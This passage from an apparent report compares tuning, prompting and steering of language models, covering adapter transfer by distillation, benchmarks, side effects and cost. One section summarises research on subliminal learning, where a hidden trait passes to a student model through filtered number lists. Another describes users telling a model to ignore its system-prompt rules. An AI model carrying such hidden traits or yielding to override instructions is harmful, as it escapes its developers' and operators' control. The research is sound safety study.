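A developer who kept the original examples can train the new model on them. Otherwise, the developer can use distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. The old model supplies the labels, so the developer needs only inputs, which another model can generate if necessary. Xia and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, Trans-LoRA, works across model families but takes about as long as training the original adapter.

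In November 2026, Chen and colleagues presented Heirloom, which they built for personal adapters on phones. Their main test used data from 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. For each person, they trained an adapter on three quarters of the films and tested it on the rest, rotating which quarter was used for testing. They started each personal adapter from a general one trained on films tagged by other people. This general adapter represented the one a phone maker might supply.

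When the phone upgrades to a new model, the old personal model reads up to 128 film descriptions without their tags and assigns a probability to each of the 15 tags. The phone saves these probabilities, which take up less than 4 kilobytes for 128 films. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to match the saved probabilities. The models' different vocabularies don't matter because both can score the same 15 tags.

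| Accuracy in movie tagging | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model, general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Distilled from the old general model | 43.7% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Distilled from the old personal model, invented films | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| Distilled from the old personal model, user's films | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
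| New model, retrained on the user's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Dropping the personal adapter lowered the score by 15.4 and 12.1 points on the two Qwen upgrades and by 13.7 points on the Phi upgrade. Distillation on the user's films recovered all of the loss on the Qwen upgrades and nearly all of it on the Phi upgrade. Distillation came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own tags.

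The old adapter had learned from these same films, so its predictions largely reproduce the missing tags. That makes the test easier than moving a behaviour to entirely new inputs. The films that the new model invented gave results 10 to 14 points above the general adapter, which is better evidence that the old model's outputs convey a person's preferences. Results were much worse with the old general model as the teacher, so the improvement comes mainly from the personal adapter and not from extra practice at tagging.

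A distilled model also inherits the old model's mistakes. On the smaller Qwen upgrade, the distilled model mistagged 14% of the films that the old model had tagged correctly. The retrained model mistagged 21% of them but corrected more of the old model's errors.

The method worked less well on longer histories and free text. For 100 users who rated products, distillation with 128 of each user's 450 training reviews gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% before the upgrade. Distillation with all 450 gave 74.5%, and retraining with the users' ratings gave 75.1%. In a test with ten users, retraining on real headlines also beat distillation at writing headlines in each user's style. In that task the old model writes one headline per article, which contains less information than a probability for every possible answer.

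On a OnePlus 15 phone, the move to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery for a user with 83 stored films. Retraining with tags took about 10 minutes and used 5.3%, mainly because it passed through the films twice instead of eight times. Distillation on 512 invented films would take more than two hours and use an estimated 69% of the battery. These times depend more on the phone than on the method. The 38-minute run trained on about 93,000 tokens at 43 tokens a second. By the earlier estimates, one data-centre accelerator could process that many tokens in about four seconds.

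### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from the content of a teacher model's answers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the procedure and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter the lists, train a student model on 10,000 of them and ask it for its favourite animal.

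The replication confirmed the effect in a Qwen model, and new tests found it for other preferences too. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model told to admire Donald Trump, the model named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a model trained on ordinary number lists. A Gemma model showed a smaller effect and a Ministral model almost none.

The original explanation of subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. The explanation gives no reason to expect this when the student's weights are arranged differently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a shared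 base model as a condition for the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences could be passed between OLMo and Qwen through numbers, and found no transfer in either direction.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They trained many small models on numbers from teachers with an animal preference and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student:

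| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These counts are too high to be chance, but the effect is usually weak between unrelated models. Most of the models had only 160 million weights. The strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

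Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the preference is less hidden. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the comparison, almost none of the preference transferred from a model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

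Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at certain adapter ranks, disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually vanished when the model was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

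Subliminal learning is too unreliable for moving a wanted behaviour to a new architecture. It is more important as a risk when a developer distils one version of a model into another version of the same base, because the second version may still acquire a trait after the developer removes every mention of it from the data. Using a different base offers only partial protection. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

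### Distillation between companies

Ordinary distillation needs neither shared weights nor access to the teacher's weights, so one company can use it on another's model. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

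A company that wants to keep a tuned behaviour when it changes models should keep the training examples and the tests. If it can't keep the examples, it should keep some typical inputs and a working copy of the old model until the new one has learned from it. The old adapter file is of little use by itself, but with its base model it can still label as much new training data as the company needs.

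## When is tuning worth its cost, compared with prompting or steering?

A prompt is usually the best first choice for a behaviour that a developer can describe in a few sentences. Prompting often controls the output as well as tuning or steering does, with fewer side effects. Tuning is worthwhile when prompts don't produce the behaviour reliably, or when it lets a small model replace a much larger one. Simple steering vectors take almost no compute but are often weak, and the stronger ones need training too.

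### Five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared tuning, prompting and steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to answer ordinary requests while working the concept into its answers. The training data contained 72 example answers for each concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

A language model then marked every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

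score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so a model can't do well by talking about the bridge and ignoring the question.

When the benchmark came out in January 2025, prompting did best:

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2, 2 billion weights | Gemma-2, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
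| LoReFT | Hidden states, by a trained rule | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | All weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, by a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | Hidden states, by an untrained vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Wu and colleagues rank fine-tuning second, but they count LoReFT as fine-tuning. LoReFT learns a change to the hidden states without changing the weights, so it is a form of steering in the sense used here. By that definition, the best steering method beat LoRA on both models.

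The task also suits prompting unusually well, because the prompt can name the concept. Even so, full fine-tuning performed almost as well as prompting on the small model. The larger model followed instructions much better, and prompting's lead over full fine-tuning was wider.

### Steering vectors that need training

A method called RePS narrowed the gap for steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train a vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without it (y⁻). With the vector added, the model should prefer y⁺, so training raises this margin:

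Δ = β · log p(y⁺) / length(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) / length(y⁻)

The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the original model gives y⁺ a much lower probability than y⁻. DPO, by contrast, penalises moving away from the original model. RePS drops that penalty because the original model is bound to give a low probability to an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

A second margin trains the opposite behaviour. When the software removes the part of each hidden state that points along the vector, the model should prefer y⁻. If the vector is (1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

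At one layer of the 9-billion-weight model, the RePS vector scored 0.89, compared with 0.63 for ReFT-r1 and 1.08 for prompting. Much of the gain over ReFT-r1 comes from better training practice, since a vector trained by ordinary imitation reached 0.79 after the researchers varied its strength during training and searched for good settings. On a Gemma-3 model with 27 billion weights, RePS scored 1.27, ordinary imitation 1.23 and prompting 1.55.

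The search took 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones. Competitive steering therefore requires a search for settings, which is also one of the most compute-intensive parts of tuning.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, closed the remaining gap on this benchmark by imitating prompts. They measured how a prompt changes the hidden states and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method learns when to push:

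h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned. The software adds nothing at a token where h·w + b is −2, and adds 3αz where it is 3. The best version, A-PSR, does this in every layer and trains the steered hidden states to match the prompted ones. It scored 0.87 on the smaller Gemma-2 model and 1.12 on the larger one, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting.

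On instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections, prompting still worked better than steering for the 9-billion-parameter model. The model followed 86% of the instructions with a prompt, at most 72% with steering, and 93% with both. Some of these instructions contain a number, which a single steering vector can't express.

### Side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models with a suite called SteerScope, which includes eleven measures of side effects, among them mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and needless refusals. Every steering method that beat prompting at making the model express a concept also caused more side effects. For example, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

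The comparison hardly depends on how much weight each side effect gets. The researchers tried a million random weightings, and in 99.9% of them, no other method on the larger model beat prompting on both counts. A developer who needs the strongest possible effect may still accept the damage from A-PSR.

The study also shows how fine-tuning changed the smaller model's marks on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column gives the share of the overall gain that remained when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

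| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Both kinds of fine-tuned model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompted model did, but their answers strayed further from the question. The training data probably explains some of this. The model that wrote the example answers was told to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and the tuned models learned to do the same.

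The tests also put LoRA at a disadvantage. The adapters had rank 4 and changed one attention matrix in each of four layers, while Thinking Machines got much better results from adapters on the feed-forward matrices. The tests covered a range of strengths for most steering methods but only full strength for LoRA, although a developer can scale down an adapter just as easily.

Steering's success also depends on the kind of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used simple difference vectors to steer the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 towards 50 behaviours. For personality traits, steering scored 91 out of 100, compared with 88 for prompting. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51, compared with 89 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts of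 someone's life. Steering also cut the average coherence of the answers from about 88 to 49, though that average may include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice.

### Safety under attack

Wang and colleagues, who claimed that tuning takes a lot of compute and is hard to scale and transfer, found that steering prevented harmful output better than prompting did. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick the features that most clearly separate safe answers from unsafe ones and build the steering vector from those.

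A table in their appendix includes a fine-tuned model for comparison, unlike their main table. In the table below, safety is the average score on two tests, one of attacks designed to get past a model's defences and one of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Mathematics is the score on GSM8K.

| Gemma-2, 9 billion weights | Base model: safety | Base model: mathematics | Instruction-tuned model: safety | Instruction-tuned model: mathematics |
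|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.0 | 67.6 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2 | 67.5 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 69.1 | 94.6 | 76.5 |
| DPO | 69.8 | 69.8 | 98.5 | 75.4 |
| Simple steering vector | 79.9 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 75.2 |
| Their steering method | 83.5 | 65.1 | 97.6 | 71.7 |

Steering clearly performed best on the base model. On the instruction-tuned model, the kind companies offer to users, DPO was the safest and barely lowered the mathematics score, while the new steering method lowered it by 4 points. According to the paper's text, steering fell short of both kinds of tuning on this model, but in the paper's safety scores, both steering methods were slightly above supervised fine-tuning.

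In the table, Google's own post-training made the model 24 points safer than the base model, about the same improvement as the new steering method made on the base. The best steering results come from steering an already tuned model.

Steering did have two practical advantages. It needed only four pairs of examples to raise the base model's defence against attacks from 62% to 75%, and an operator can adjust its strength at any time. The usable range is limited, however, because at high strengths the model blocked every attack but its fluency fell sharply.

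A prompt's main weakness is that a user can tell the model to ignore it. Wu and colleagues tested this on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, using rules like those in a system prompt, the text that an operator places before a conversation. When users told the model to ignore the rule, prompting scored at most 0.28 out of 2 for keeping to it, while a RePS vector scored 0.73. Larger models were easier to turn against their rules because they follow all instructions better, including the attacker's. The test didn't include LoRA, but a weight change should share some of the vector's resistance, since neither is text that the user can contradict.

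### After how many requests does tuning pay for itself?

A model needs to be tuned only once, but it has to process an instruction in its prompt with every request. Processing an instruction of T tokens takes 2·N·T FLOPs on a model with N weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs for 1,000 tokens and 8 billion weights. The 20-minute fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so tuning uses less computation than prompting after 30,000 requests, if the tuned model no longer needs the instruction.

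The size of the model cancels out. With D training tokens, the break-even point is

6·N·D / (2·N·T) = 3·D / T requests

With LoRA, tuning recovers the compute spent on training after about 2·D / T requests, or 20,000. Replacing a short instruction takes many more requests because each one saves less compute. The handwritten safety prompt in the table above has about 30 tokens, so the full fine-tuning run would need a million requests to break even.

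Prompt caching raises all these numbers. If the instruction is already in the KV cache, the model only has to compute attention between each later token and the 1,000 stored ones. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this takes 4 × 32 × 4,096 × 1,000 FLOPs per later token, or about 5.2 × 10⁸. If a question and its answer total 500 tokens, the instruction adds 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per request, about one-sixtieth of the amount without caching.

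| Requests needed to pay for the run | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 30,000 | 1.8 million |
| LoRA | 20,000 | 1.2 million |

The cache takes some memory, about 131 megabytes for 1,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-16 adapter for the same model takes 84.

By this measure, a simple steering vector beats both. Applying it takes 4,096 additions per token, and computing it from 144 examples of 200 tokens each takes about a second on one accelerator.

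But few developers should tune a model just to avoid sending an instruction, because the saving per request is tiny. The full run costs about 70 cents, and reading the uncached instruction costs about two thousandths of a cent per request. If collecting examples and testing the tuned model costs $1,000 more than writing and testing a prompt, tuning pays for itself only after 45 million requests without caching, or 2.7 billion with it.

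A better way to save money is to tune a small model until it can replace a large one. Running a model with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion saves about 6.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs on a 500-token request. This saving covers the cost of the tuning run after 7,700 requests, or after about 12 million if the extra $1,000 of work is included. Caching an instruction does not remove the saving, because the large model still has to process every new token. Tuning saves money only if the small model can then do the job, which is more likely for a narrow task.

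Ostermann and colleagues argue that the choice shouldn't rest on efficiency alone. They recommend changing weights when the new behaviour should be lasting and broad, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the situation. The experiments mostly fit this advice, but they also suggest trying a prompt before tuning or steering, even for lasting changes.

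### Do prompts and steering vectors move to a new model?

Steering has the transfer problem too. A steering vector is a list of numbers for one layer of one model. If the next model has wider layers, the vector doesn't fit, and even if the widths match, the same direction may have a different meaning. The developer has to run the examples through the new model and choose the layer and strength again. Recomputing the vector is quick if it is a difference of averages, but RePS or A-PSR requires another training run.

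Methods that rely on a second network are also harder to use when no one has published one for the model in question. Wang and colleagues relied on sparse autoencoders that other groups had already trained for Gemma and Llama. When they wanted to control how long a reasoning model thinks, they found no public autoencoder for it and used a simple vector instead. Steering also requires access to a model's internal signals, so a customer who can only send text to a company's model can't use it.

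Prompts transfer best because they are text, which any model can read, but they may work differently on a new model. Apple, which is ending support for adapters, also advises developers on revising prompts for new versions of its model. Training examples are just as portable, but the developer has to repeat the training run. The developer has to repeat the tests with all three methods.

### Training a steering effect into the weights

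CASAL, a method from Meta, combines steering with tuning. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use it to make a model decline questions it can't answer correctly. They ask the model each question ten times and label the question known if at least seven answers are right, and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They then average the hidden states at the end of the questions, separately for known and unknown ones, and use the difference as a steering vector.

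An ordinary steering system would now have to add the vector during every conversation. CASAL instead trains one layer to produce the steered hidden states by itself. For each question, the target is

t = a + α·v

where a is the layer's original output and v points towards "unknown" for unknown questions and the opposite way for known ones. Training adjusts the layer's weights to reduce the squared distance between its output and t, and the developer then puts the layer back into the model. Unlike a constant vector, the changed weights can push known and unknown questions apart.

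The training takes little computation because the loss depends only on that layer, so no gradient has to pass through the rest of the model. CASAL used less than a thirtieth of LoRA's FLOPs per token, and with 640 examples it matched or beat SFT, DPO and GRPO trained on 12,800. The saving per token may be larger, because the paper undercounts LoRA's FLOPs. But neither figure includes asking each question ten times. The other methods in the comparison needed this step too, and it may well take more computation than the training.

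The tuned model gave made-up answers about 30% to 40% less often. Its scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. On questions that the original model could answer, accuracy stayed about the same in two of three datasets but fell from 91% to 85% in the third.

After training, CASAL is an ordinary weight change, so it adds no computation to a request. However, nobody can reduce its strength during a conversation, and the whole procedure has to be repeated for each new model. CASAL still shows that tuning a narrow behaviour can take far less compute than even LoRA does.

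### OpenAI withdraws tuning as a service

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers tune its models on their own examples, between May 2026 and January 2027. Models already tuned will remain available only as long as their base models do, and customers can't keep copies because OpenAI doesn't give them the weights.

For these customers, the risk of tuning was larger than the cost of any training run, because they could lose both the tuned model and the means of making a new one. With some revision, they could have kept using a prompt after the change, and they can still use their training examples to tune an open model.

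Other companies, such as Baseten, still sell tuning, and the laboratories that build the models still use it. Yang and colleagues describe SFT, DPO and GRPO as the predominant fine-tuning methods in production systems, and DeepSeek has sharply raised its spending on reinforcement learning. Prompts work as well as they do on current models largely because developers have already tuned those models to follow instructions.
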